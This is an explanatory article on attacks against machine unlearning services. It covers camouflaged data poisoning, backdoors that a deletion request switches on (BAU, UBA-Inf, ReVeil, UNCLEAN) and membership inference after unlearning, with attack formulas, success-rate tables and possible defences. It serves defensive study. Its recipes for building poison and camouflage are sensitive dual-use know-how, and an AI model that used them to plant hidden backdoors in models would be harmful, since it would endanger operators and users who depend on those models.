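# Attacks on machine unlearning services: during training, through deletion requests, and after unlearning

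## How an unlearning service works and where attackers can enter

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it resembles one trained without certain data. It is needed because deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from the record. Training spreads the influence of each example across the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers, so nobody can remove one person's data by deleting particular parameters. An unlearning service is a hosted model that answers queries and whose operator accepts requests to unlearn data. Outsiders therefore have an unusual power, because granting one person's deletion request changes the model for everyone who uses it.

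The main reason to offer such a service is privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance after they withdraw consent or where a company processed the data unlawfully. People use this right more than most of their other data rights, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators. Companies can refuse a request on several legal grounds. The French regulator's guidance, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies the right to models trained on personal data as well as to stored files, unless the model is anonymous, meaning roughly that nobody can extract personal data from it. Operators also have their own reasons to unlearn, such as removing copyrighted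 material or outdated medical or navigation data (Liu, Ye and colleagues, *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, 2024).

### One request, from upload to updated model

An imaginary website sorts photographs into categories such as dogs, beaches and weddings. Two years ago, a woman uploaded fifty labelled photographs, which the company used along with millions of others to train its classifier. She now wants her photographs removed.

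She is a data contributor when she supplies training data, a requesting user when she asks for deletion, and a querying user when she submits a new photograph to get a label. Many querying users never contributed any data. One account can hold all three roles, which is convenient for both ordinary users and attackers.

The company's side can also involve several parties. One firm may train the model and another may host it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain of data providers, developers, distributors and hosts, in which distributors and hosts may train the model further on their own data. A host may never have held the woman's photographs, in which case it has no training records to check her request against. If one company in the chain removes her data from its model, the other companies' versions don't change.

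Her request reaches the server that hosts the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes what usually happens next. The operator chooses an unlearning method based on the type of data, the type of model and whether thoroughness or speed matters more, then runs it to get an updated model. This account omits the step where someone checks whether the fifty photographs in the request were actually in the training set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on unlearning has simply assumed they were.

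The photographs that the operator must unlearn form the forget set F, and the rest of the training set D is the retain set R. If A is the training procedure, the model now in service is A(D). An unlearning procedure U starts from that model and uses D and F to produce a new one, U(A(D), D, F). The new model should resemble A(R), the model the operator would have had if it had never trained on F.

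"Resemble" needs a precise definition because training involves chance. The computer shuffles the data and usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same photographs give slightly different models. In *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore define the goal in terms of distributions: the range of models U might produce, with their probabilities, should be identical to, or indistinguishable from, the range A might produce from R. Exact unlearning achieves this by full or partial retraining, so that the forget set has no influence on the new model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to come close with less computation.

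An operator can fail by removing too little, which leaves traces of the photographs in the model, or by removing more than the forget set's own influence. The second error, called over-unlearning, makes the model worse at classifying other people's photographs. Attackers also exploit the fact that the definition puts no condition on the retain set, R. If R contains something harmful, a service that works perfectly will return a harmful model.

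### Four ways to unlearn

Full retraining is the obvious method. The operator deletes F and trains again from scratch on R, which meets the definition by construction. This requires repeating the whole training run for each request or batch of requests, and keeping a complete copy of the training data. Grasshoff and colleagues report that many regard retraining as the method most faithful to the GDPR, and that lawyers disagree about whether one person can demand it.

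Sharded retraining reduces the computation needed to delete data. Its best-known form is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). Before training, the operator divides the data into separate shards and trains a small model on each. To answer a query, the service combines the small models' predictions, for example by a vote. When data must be deleted, the operator retrains only the small models whose shards held it. Within each shard, the operator adds the data in slices and saves the model after each slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the deleted item was added.

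How much retraining this avoids depends on where the photographs are. With twenty equal shards, deleting fifty photographs from a single shard means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. If the same fifty are scattered at random, they will fall in eighteen or nineteen of the shards on average, which removes most of the saving. SISA gives exact unlearning, but the operator has to adopt it before training, store many versions of the model, and often accept some loss of accuracy because each small model is trained on less data. Huang and colleagues still describe efficient exact unlearning for neural networks as an open question.

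Gradient ascent, by contrast, works on a model that already exists. Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on its training examples, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent moves them the other way for the forget set:

w ← w + η ∇L(F)

Here w stands for the parameters, L(F) for the loss on the forget set, ∇L(F) for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. Some variants also train on the retain set, or penalise the model for changing its answers there. All this takes very little computation. Huang and colleagues made one pass over the forget set in batches of 128 images, so unlearning a forget set smaller than one batch took a single parameter update. However, the method has no formal guarantee, and the formula doesn't specify when to stop. The loss on the woman's photographs can keep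 rising long after the model has passed the point where it resembled A(R).

Influence-function updates try to work out where that point is. The operator estimates how the parameters would have differed if F had been absent, and shifts them by that amount. In the simplest case, where the loss is a plain sum over examples and training has reached its minimum, the update is

w ← w + H⁻¹ ∇L(F)

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set, a table of numbers that describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. The direction is that of gradient ascent, corrected for curvature, and the correction also fixes the size of the step. It is expensive, though. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for an image classifier with ten million parameters it would have a hundred trillion entries, and operators of neural networks have to approximate it. For simple models, a version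 of this method known as certified removal comes with a statistical guarantee, valid as long as the approximation error stays under a set bound.

Such guarantees don't carry over easily to the models companies use. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, notes that most unlearning theory covers models with few parameters and convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Modern neural networks have many parameters and non-convex losses. An auditor who is told that a company used an approximate method therefore still doesn't know how much of the data's influence remains.

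### Who runs such services in 2026

Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that unlearning had "not yet been widely deployed", and gave this as a reason why publishing their attack carried little risk. Two years later, unlearning still does not seem to be widely deployed in the kind of service in the photograph example, where a person asks for a deletion and the company unlearns the data from a live model.

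Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams delete the source data wherever they store it and keep it out of future training, but leave existing models alone. Kota argues that unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to be the basis of compliance, while anyone can audit whether a record has stayed out of the next training run. Kota also admits that nobody has tested this position in enforcement. Regulators aren't pressing hard so far. CNIL considers unlearning a promising line of research and accepts that the cost of retraining can be disproportionate, though it warns that its view on what is feasible may change with the state of the art. The European board surveyed 764 organisations about erasure and found seven recurring problems, which include back-ups, retention periods and staff training but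 not trained models.

Sometimes a company deletes an entire model. This removes the data's influence, but it isn't unlearning, because there is no updated model to serve. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, did this in 2026, saying it had deleted three million photographs from the dating site OkCupid and the facial-recognition models trained on them. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* describes an earlier settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required a photo-app company to do much the same.

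Commercial unlearning products exist. In March 2026 Hirundo, which sells an unlearning platform, announced that it had joined a partner programme run by the computer maker HPE. HPE's customers can use the software to remove sensitive data or unwanted behaviour from their models. Hirundo named no customer in the announcement and described no way for the public to submit requests. It also lists government bodies among the organisations that trust it, but this is the company's own claim. The operator of such a tool chooses what to unlearn, so an outside attacker has no request form to abuse but could still plant training data or query the model after an update.

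A company could run a full unlearning service without announcing it, but the experimental evidence on attacks comes largely from laboratories, where researchers build the service and then attack it themselves. Huang and colleagues, for example, used image classifiers trained on two public photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and submitted requests to unlearn between ten and a hundred images. Such experiments show that an attack is possible against a given method, but not how often anyone tries it or how well it would work against an operator with a fraud team.

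### Where attackers can enter

Attacks on unlearning services mostly reuse techniques known from ordinary machine learning. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds crafted examples, called poison data, to the training set to make the model misbehave. The goal may be to lower the model's overall accuracy or to make it fail on particular inputs, such as photographs of one person. A backdoor is a targeted attack that is activated by a small pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add a yellow sticker to the corner of some training photographs and falsely label them "dog". The trained model then classifies ordinary photographs correctly but labels any photograph with the sticker as a dog. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

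Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether a given photograph was in the training set. It usually relies on models' tendency to be more confident about examples they were trained on. One common method is to train imitation models on data the attacker controls, record how their answers differ between photographs that were in their training data and photographs that weren't, and train another model to detect the difference. Auditors use the same technique to test whether a model has actually unlearned an item.

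Liu and colleagues sort attacks on unlearning services by when they happen, who carries them out, what the attacker wants and how much the attacker knows. In the training phase, data contributors can plant examples. In the unlearning phase, while the operator carries out a deletion, requesting users can attack through what they ask for. In the post-unlearning phase, the operator serves the updated model, and querying users can study its outputs. An attacker who combines roles is generally stronger, and a single account in the photograph service is enough to combine them.

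An attacker may want the updated model to make more mistakes in general, or to make one specific mistake. Other attackers want information about the deleted data. The survey also allows for less obvious aims, such as increasing the operator's computing bill or making the model unfair to some groups.

A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and, in the survey's strict sense, also the data and the training and unlearning algorithms. A black-box attacker sees only answers to queries, and grey-box covers everything in between. Researchers use these labels loosely, so readers should check what they mean in each experiment. The black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues doesn't know the parameters, but in the main experiments it knows which unlearning algorithm the operator uses, holds part of the training data, and can learn what the model's loss on the retain set would be after a trial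 request, which few real services would tell a stranger.

A direct attack is a harmful deletion request that needs no preparation of the training data. The attacker might take a photograph, change its pixels slightly, and ask the service to unlearn the altered version as if it had been in the training set. An operator who uses gradient ascent will update the model's parameters using a gradient computed from that image, and the attacker has chosen the changes so that this update damages the model's answers on everyone else's photographs. An operator who retrains from stored records is safe from this attack because the altered photograph isn't among the records, so there is nothing to remove.

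Preconditioned attacks exploit that protection. The attacker first adds two batches of photographs to the training set. The first batch is poison data, pictures with the yellow sticker and the label "dog". The second is camouflage data, which cancel the poison's effect for as long as they stay in the training set. They might be pictures with the same sticker and their correct labels. The company trains on both batches, the model learns to ignore the sticker, and a test for backdoors finds little. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second batch. The request is genuine because the attacker uploaded those photographs and the company trained on them. After the deletion, the model corresponds to one trained on only the clean data and the poison, so it labels pictures with the sticker as "dog".

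Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack, because the harmful model is A(R), the model the operator is supposed to deliver. An approximate method that left some of the camouflage's influence behind might weaken the attack, but no operator could defend incomplete unlearning as a safety measure.

Attackers who want information can wait until the deletion is done, then compare the model's answers from before and after the update. The photographs on which the answers differ most are good candidates for the ones the woman asked to remove, so her request for privacy can draw attention to her. Retraining doesn't prevent this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues cite experiments in which the outputs of SISA models before and after a deletion revealed which items the operator had deleted.

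A live service can't always keep these phases separate, because deletion requests and ordinary queries arrive at the same time. Liu and colleagues relay an argument from earlier research that either order of handling them causes problems. If the operator carries out the deletion first, the queries have to wait and the service suffers. If it answers the queries first, the answers come from the old model, which is still influenced by the data it has been asked to remove, and an attacker can use them for membership inference. Operators prolong the old model's use when they process deletion requests in batches or replace the model on one server at a time. During a server-by-server replacement, some servers answer with the old model and others with the new one, so an attacker can submit the same photograph to both.

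## Screening training data for poison that other data hide

An operator can first try to stop a preconditioned attack when contributors upload their data. Screening is unlikely to work if every upload looks like an ordinary photograph with the right label, which is what camouflaged poisoning, the attack in *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), aims for. The attack needs no trigger. The attacker picks one target image from outside the training data and wants the model to give it a particular wrong label while still classifying everything else correctly.

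In their example, a social media platform uses a classifier to sort posts into "safe" and "unsafe". The attacker has a compromising picture of a politician and wants the platform to let it through shortly before an election. Ordinary poison would take effect as soon as the platform deployed the model, which might be months too early. With camouflage, the attacker chooses the date by sending a deletion request.

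### From upload to misclassification

Write S_cl for the clean data, S_po for the attacker's poison and S_ca for the attacker's camouflage. The training set is then

D = S_cl + S_po + S_ca

The operator trains on all of it. The camouflage cancels the poison, so the model A(D) labels the target correctly and does about as well on other images as a model trained on S_cl alone. The attacker then asks the operator to delete S_ca. The forget set is F = S_ca, and what remains is

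R = D − S_ca = S_cl + S_po

The operator retrains on R and deploys the resulting model, A(S_cl + S_po). Nothing now cancels the poison, so the model gives the target the attacker's label.

Perfect retraining doesn't help, because the poison sits in the retain set and nobody asked to delete it. Di and colleagues used retraining from scratch in nearly all their experiments because every other unlearning method is meant to approximate its result. SISA should fail too. If 300 camouflage images are scattered over twenty shards, the operator has to retrain all twenty small models, each on clean data plus its share of the poison. Di and colleagues didn't have the resources to test this. Retraining after the attack doesn't fix the model either, because any unidentified poison goes into the new one, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*.

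The attack also works without an unlearning service. Under the policy that Kota at Microsoft defends, deletions affect only future training, so the poison takes effect at the next training run and the attacker loses only control over the timing.

### How correctly labelled images can do harm

In one experiment, the target was a picture of a deer that the attacker wanted the model to classify as a bird. The poison was pictures of birds labelled "bird", and the camouflage was pictures of deer labelled "deer". The attacker had changed the pixel values in these pictures by at most ε, which was 8 or 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because a person who checks the images against their labels should find nothing wrong. Di and colleagues concede that this standard is subjective.

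To choose the pixel changes, the attacker would ideally find those that make a fully trained model most likely to call the deer a bird. But testing any candidate set of changes would take a whole training run. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced a cheaper method, gradient matching, which Di and colleagues adopted. Training moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training images. So the attacker adjusts the birds until the direction that lowers their loss is also the direction that lowers the loss for calling the deer a bird. The quantity to minimise is

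φ(Δ) = 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(target, "bird"), Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, "bird") )

where xᵢ is a bird picture, Δᵢ the change to its pixels, ℓ the loss on one image, and cos the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When the gradients point the same way, φ is zero. Ideally they would match at every stage of training. The attacker settles for matching them at one fixed set of parameters, those of a model trained on S_cl.

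After making the poison, the attacker makes the camouflage. They train a model on S_cl + S_po so that it misclassifies the target, then repeat the procedure on that model with deer pictures and the label "deer". Training on these images pushes the model's prediction for the target back towards the correct label. Each set took about an hour and a half to make.

Di and colleagues also describe a simpler kind of camouflage, label flipping, for models that choose between two classes. Write the classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and suppose that the loss is linear, ℓ = −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's score for image x. For every poison image (x, y) the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, (x, −y). The two losses add up to

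−y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0

whatever the parameters are, so training on all of D is the same as training on S_cl. The cancellation is perfect, but every copy carries a visibly wrong label, and an operator can catch the attack by searching for identical images with different labels.

### How often it works

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 900 pictures per class. Imagewoof contains only dog breeds. For label flipping, Di and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two, animals and machines, and trained a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier. The other models were neural networks.

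Di and colleagues count camouflage as successful only among the runs in which the poison worked. The last column below therefore multiplies the published poisoning and camouflage success rates to give the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

| Data and model | Poison / camouflage, as % of clean data | Pixel limit ε | Target wrong after deletion | Of those, target right before deletion | Whole attack |
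|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (two classes), SVM, label flipping | 0.2 / 0.2 | 16 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes), SVM, gradient matching | 0.2 / 0.4 | 16 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 16 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 16 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 16 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 / 1 | 8 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
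| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 / 1 | 16 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Imagenette, VGG-16 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 16 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 16 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 6.6 / 6.6 | 16 | 50% | 75% | 38% |

These experiments are small. Most neural-network rows are based on about five runs, so "80%" means four runs out of five. Results also varied between sets of trials. With ResNet-18, 1% poison, 1% camouflage and ε = 16, the camouflage worked in 80% of runs in one set and 20% in another, although the attacker may have had more attempts at optimising the images in the better set. The tables show that the attack is possible and often works on CIFAR-10, but an operator can't use them to estimate how likely it is to work on a given model.

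Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a serious threat, because the attacker can test the attack privately and deploy only a version that works. Ten attempts at 20% each would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. But in the experiments, each new random seed also selected a new target, and an attacker who cares about one politician's photograph can't switch to an easier one.

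Attack success varies a lot between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching, without camouflage, on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes. They tried all nine wrong labels for each picture and trained eight models per attempt. With poison at 1% of the training data, the average success rate was 79%. But the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of picture and label, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

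### What the attacker has to have

The attacker needs a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, poison and camouflage each make up 0.6% of the training set, or 300 images. All the poison carries one label and all the camouflage another, so each set equals 6% of the 5,000 training images in its class. On Imagenette, the poison amounts to roughly 600 images in a class of about 950, which a single contributor would be unlikely to supply unnoticed.

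Smaller amounts of poison can work on some targets. When Xu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time on the most vulnerable dog pictures and 26% on the most resistant. None of these experiments shows whether an attacker on a site with ten million photographs would need the same percentage of poisoned images or only the same number.

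Camouflage increases the amount of data the attacker must supply. With 1% poison on ResNet-18, it worked in 80% of the successful poisonings when the attacker also supplied 1% camouflage, and in 40% when the attacker supplied half as much. More poison is harder to hide, as the 2 / 1 row in the table shows. Attacking several targets at once is harder still. When Di and colleagues divided the same 2% of data among ten targets, poisoning succeeded 21% of the time and camouflage worked in 15% of those cases, so both worked about 3% of the time.

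What the attacker must know may be the bigger obstacle. The attacker must have the target image before the operator trains the model, know the model's architecture, and be able to compute gradients on a similarly trained model. In practice, this requires the training data or something close to it. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) therefore classes the attack as white-box, while Liu and colleagues call it grey-box. An outsider has no such access on a website full of other people's private photographs, but a company that trains mostly on public datasets is far more exposed.

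Di and colleagues found that images made for one architecture could work on another, in three runs per pair of models, but the attacker still knew the training data. Xu and colleagues note that poisoning attacks are much less effective when the attacker has to rely on a substitute model. Trigger-based versions may require less of the attacker, since *ReVeil* (2025) describes camouflage that an attacker can make without access to the provider's model.

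### Whether the poison survives filtering

A common filter uses the features that a trained network extracts to measure how far each image lies from the average of its class, then discards the distant ones. Di and colleagues applied this measure to a successful ResNet-18 attack and found that the poison and camouflage images were distributed much like clean images of the same classes, so the distance would have been of little use for filtering them out.

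Removing the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence doesn't work well either. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tested this on gradient-matching poison and found that it removed mostly clean data. Gradients were a more useful signal. Early in training, before the poison has taken effect, the gradients of effective poison images move away from those of their class and become very different from one another. An operator can look for these isolated points and drop them.

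Di and colleagues mention this defence as one that might stop their attack, but they didn't test it, and it may not work as well here. Camouflage images push the target towards its correct label, so their gradients may look more like those of ordinary images, and their presence could also change how the poison behaves during training. Missing some camouflage needn't matter if the filter catches the poison. Removing the camouflage but leaving the poison would trigger the attack before release, which is at least a better time to discover it than afterwards.

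Changes to the training procedure can also hinder the attacker. When Di and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated the training images, poisoning success fell from 100% to 60%, although the camouflage became more reliable. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that standard clean-label poison fails if the operator unexpectedly uses adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered images. It then builds a poison for attackers who do expect adversarial training. Most filters are similarly limited. They have a track record against known attacks, but *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) stresses that there is no proof they will stop new ones.

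### Whether approximate unlearning removes enough camouflage

The attack depends on the operator removing the camouflage. Di and colleagues tested one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning, in which the operator records the parameter change from every training batch. To delete an image, the operator subtracts the changes from all batches that contained it and then briefly trains on the remaining data. The poison took effect in 40% of the runs, and the camouflage had hidden it in all of those. But the manipulated models had a validation accuracy of 72% to 77%, against 91% for the clean model. An operator would notice such a drop, so the result is weak evidence that the attack stays hidden under approximate unlearning.

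Other methods may fail to remove the camouflage at all. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) planted gradient-matching poison in 1.5% of CIFAR-10 and tested whether eight approximate methods could unlearn every poison image using up to a tenth of the original training computation. None matched retraining, although gradient ascent reduced the poison's effect on the image classifier. Similarly, in *MUBox* (2025), four methods tested with mislabelled images restored accuracy but left the attack's success rate high.

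Pawelczyk and colleagues deleted poison rather than camouflage, but the attacker makes both by the same procedure, and the researchers' explanation could apply to either. In simplified models, they found that poison shifts the parameters further than the same number of clean images does, and in directions in which further training on clean images barely changes the parameters. If camouflage does this too, it could go on suppressing the poison long after the operator reports the camouflage deleted, and the attacker would have to wait for a full retraining for the poison to take effect.

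An operator can't easily tell which case applies. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard membership inference test even though the data's influence remained, so a good score doesn't show that the camouflage is gone.

### Checks when data arrive

Searching for identical images with conflicting labels takes little computation and catches label flipping. For gradient matching, checking the pattern of contributions is more promising. An operator can record which account supplied each image and when, and limit the share of any label's images that can come from a single account or a group of linked accounts. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a limit of 1% per label would have forced the attacker to spread the images over at least six accounts. That would hinder an amateur but only inconvenience an attacker who can create accounts in bulk. The records will also help whoever later has to judge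 the deletion request.

Operators can give extra protection to the images that an attacker is most likely to choose. Xu and colleagues train a model many times on clean data and score each image by how often the model classifies it correctly throughout training. Images with low scores are usually easier to attack. A single trained model's confidence can't replace this score. In one comparison, two groups of images both had confidence above 99%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The score didn't predict vulnerability reliably on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Computing it also requires data that the operator knows to be clean, which a service that accepts public uploads may not have.

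Testing the first trained model can't replace these checks, because the attacker designs the camouflage to pass that test. In the ResNet-18 runs with 0.6% poison and 0.6% camouflage, accuracy averaged 82.1% for the clean model, 81.8% with poison and camouflage, and 81.9% after the camouflage was removed. Even an operator who guessed the target and tested it individually would have seen the correct label until the deletion.

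Rehearsing deletions by retraining without each large contributor's uploads doesn't help much either, because it removes the poison along with the camouflage and produces a clean model. To reveal the attack, the operator has to leave out only the camouflage. All of the camouflage carries one label in this version of the attack, so an operator could try leaving out each contributor's images one label at a time. With a thousand contributors and ten labels, that takes up to ten thousand training runs, and the operator still has to include the target among the images tested.

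## Testing for backdoors that a deletion switches on

A backdoor works on any photograph that carries the trigger, whereas the attack that Di and colleagues designed changes the label of one chosen photograph. The backdoor is therefore more useful to an attacker, but it should also be easier to find, because the operator can search for a small pattern that pushes many photographs into the same class without having to guess which photograph the attacker cares about.

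Neural Cleanse, a detector that researchers have tried against most of the attacks in this section, searches class by class for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class on any picture. Making the model label a beach photo "dog" normally takes a large patch. If the model has learned that a yellow sticker means "dog", a patch the size of the sticker is enough, so the patch for "dog" is smaller than those for other classes. The detector expresses this difference as an anomaly index and flags any class that scores above 2.

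The backdoor barely works until the operator deletes the camouflage samples. Before then, a small patch isn't enough to change the model's answer, so a scan that looks for such a patch finds nothing.

### Attacks that delete camouflage

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, built an attack of this kind called BAU. The attacker knows nothing about the model or other people's data. The trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and a setting α controls how visible it is. The attacker uses a higher α for the camouflage images than for the poison images, because a strong trigger with a correct label better cancels the effect of a weak trigger with a false label. On CIFAR-10, 300 poison images and 100 camouflage images were enough for the attack to work.

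A second version of BAU targets a single picture. The attacker makes noisy copies of it, gives five of them the false label and ten or fifteen the correct one, and later asks for the correctly labeled ones to be deleted. Deleting them raised the attack success rate from 0 to 100% on all four datasets. But the copies differ only by random noise, so an operator who searches for nearly identical images with conflicting labels has a good chance of finding them.

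Zhang and colleagues deleted the camouflage for the white square in steps of a tenth and retrained from scratch after each step. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked in 0.5% of attempts at the start and in 5% after half the camouflage was deleted. The rate then rose to 20% after seven tenths, 40% after eight tenths, 58% after nine tenths and 78% once all of it was deleted. An operator who tests the model halfway through such a series would see little sign of the backdoor.

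Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, tried to get more concealment out of each camouflage image. Their attacker also starts with triggered pictures that have correct labels, but then adjusts the pixels using influence functions, the same mathematics that some operators use to unlearn. For a camouflage image z and a poison image z′, the attacker computes

I(z, z′) = −∇θ ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x ∇θ ℓ(z)

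where ℓ is the loss on one image, θ the parameters, x the pixels of z, and H the Hessian. The last factor describes how a change to the pixels of z would alter the gradient that z contributes to training. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the trained parameters, and the first factor converts that into a change in the loss on the poison image. The attacker moves the pixels in the direction that raises this loss, so that a model trained on the camouflage fits the poison less well. No pixel changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

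The attacker can't compute these gradients on the operator's model, so they use a public network pretrained on ImageNet instead. They also need sample data for the same task, which in the experiments amounted to a tenth of the training set. With both, 200 camouflage images hid 600 poison images on CIFAR-10.

The attacker in *ReVeil* needs neither the substitute nor the sample data. They make camouflage images by adding faint random noise to pictures that contain the trigger, then submit them with correct labels. The noise adds little to the concealment, since making it a hundred times weaker raised the attack's success rate before deletion only from 17.7% to 20.6% on CIFAR-10. The concealment comes mainly from the number of camouflage images. The attacker submits five for every poison image, and when the numbers were equal, the trigger still worked in 63% of attempts.

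The attacker has to contribute a lot of data. Poison and camouflage together equal 6% of the clean training set when the trigger is a small checkerboard, and 60% when it is WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. Limits on contributions per account, which can hinder clean-label poisoning, would hinder this attacker even more. A UBA-Inf attacker, who knows more about the task, can stay under 2%.

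### Attacks that delete ordinary photographs

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, which Zihao Liu and three co-authors presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, describes an attack that uses no camouflage. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) describe its main version in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*. The attacker adds a trigger to some pictures in the target class, leaves their labels correct, and keeps the backdoor weak enough to escape known detectors. The attacker then asks the operator to delete clean pictures from the same class, which strengthens the backdoor. Another version uses no poisoned data. The attacker searches for a trigger and a set of deletions that work together, which according to *ReVeil* requires query access to the model.

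Arazzi and colleagues' own attack, UNCLEAN, spreads the trigger over several classes. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify triggered photographs as "dog". They add a nearly invisible pattern to some pictures of dogs and some pictures of beaches, all correctly labelled. The model learns to associate the pattern with both classes, so the pattern has a limited effect. The attacker then asks the operator to unlearn clean versions of the beach pictures. Unlearning damages what the model learned about beaches, including their link to the pattern, but the link between dogs and the pattern survives.

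The attacker uses an imitation model to find the pictures that least resemble the target class and puts the trigger on those. When Arazzi and colleagues chose pictures at random instead, the trigger already worked in 86% of attempts on CIFAR-10 before any deletion.

UNCLEAN was tested against five approximate methods but not against retraining, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work against retraining. The triggered beach pictures would still be in the retain set with the label "beach", and the new model would learn from them just as the old one did. Accuracy on the forget set fell to zero on all four datasets with Fisher Forgetting, which overwrites the parameters most important to the forget set. A retrained model that still had other beach pictures would recognise many of the deleted ones. Either the forget set covered a whole class or the method removed far more than the pictures'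 own influence, and the attack seems to depend on that damage.

Attackers can also use camouflage against systems other than centrally trained image classifiers. In federated learning, participants train on their own devices and send the operator only changes to the parameters. In the BadFU attack, a participant trains on poison and camouflage and later asks for the camouflage to be unlearned. The operator can't inspect the images because it never holds them. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded episodes, is vulnerable to the same approach if outsiders can supply and withdraw the recordings.

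### How well the attacks work

All rows except the last in the table are for CIFAR-10. "Other data" means camouflage. The final two columns give percentages before and after the deletion.

| Attack | Poison / other data, % of training data | Unlearning method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU, white square | 0.6 / 0.2 | Full retraining | 0.5 → 77.7 | 86.8 → 87.0 |
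| UBA-Inf, small patch | 1.2 / 0.4 | Full retraining | 21.9 → 100 | 93.3 → 93.5 |
| UBA-Inf, small patch | 2.0 / 1.0 | SISA, five shards | 17.0 → 99.9 | 88.7 → 88.7 |
| UBA-Inf, small patch | 1.2 / 0.4 | PUMA (approximate) | 21.9 → 80.4 | 93.3 → 89.5 |
| UBA-Inf, small patch | 1.2 / 0.4 | GBU (approximate) | 21.9 → 83.6 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| *ReVeil*, reduced colour depth | 3 / 15 | Exact retraining | 17.3 → 98.1 | 82.3 → about 80 |
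| AAAI 2024 attack, as rebuilt by Arazzi and colleagues | 5 / none | Not stated | 23.0 → 45.0 | Not reported |
| UNCLEAN | about 5 / none | Fisher Forgetting (approximate) | 28.3 → 92.7 | 70.8 → 70.2 |
| UNCLEAN | about 5 / none | Gradient ascent (approximate) | 28.3 → 78.6 | 70.8 → 66.3 |
| UBA-Inf, small patch, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.0 / 0.5 | Full retraining | 16.6 → 92.3 | 55.6 → 56.1 |

These rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models differ, as do the size and visibility of the triggers. UNCLEAN's classifier was right on only 71% of clean pictures, against 93% for UBA-Inf's. Arazzi and colleagues had no official code for the AAAI attack and rebuilt it from the paper, so its row shows how a competitor's version performed. Their figures for UNCLEAN's success rate on CIFAR-10 before deletion also vary, from 28% in the main results to 39% in a later comparison.

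Success rates before deletion matter as much as those after it. Apart from BAU, these backdoors work in roughly one attempt in five before any deletion, so an attacker who can submit several photographs might not need the deletion at all. BAU's lower figure may not carry over to other settings. When Huang, Mao and Zhong rebuilt the attack with their own models and trigger, before deletion it succeeded 37% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the camouflage evidently failed.

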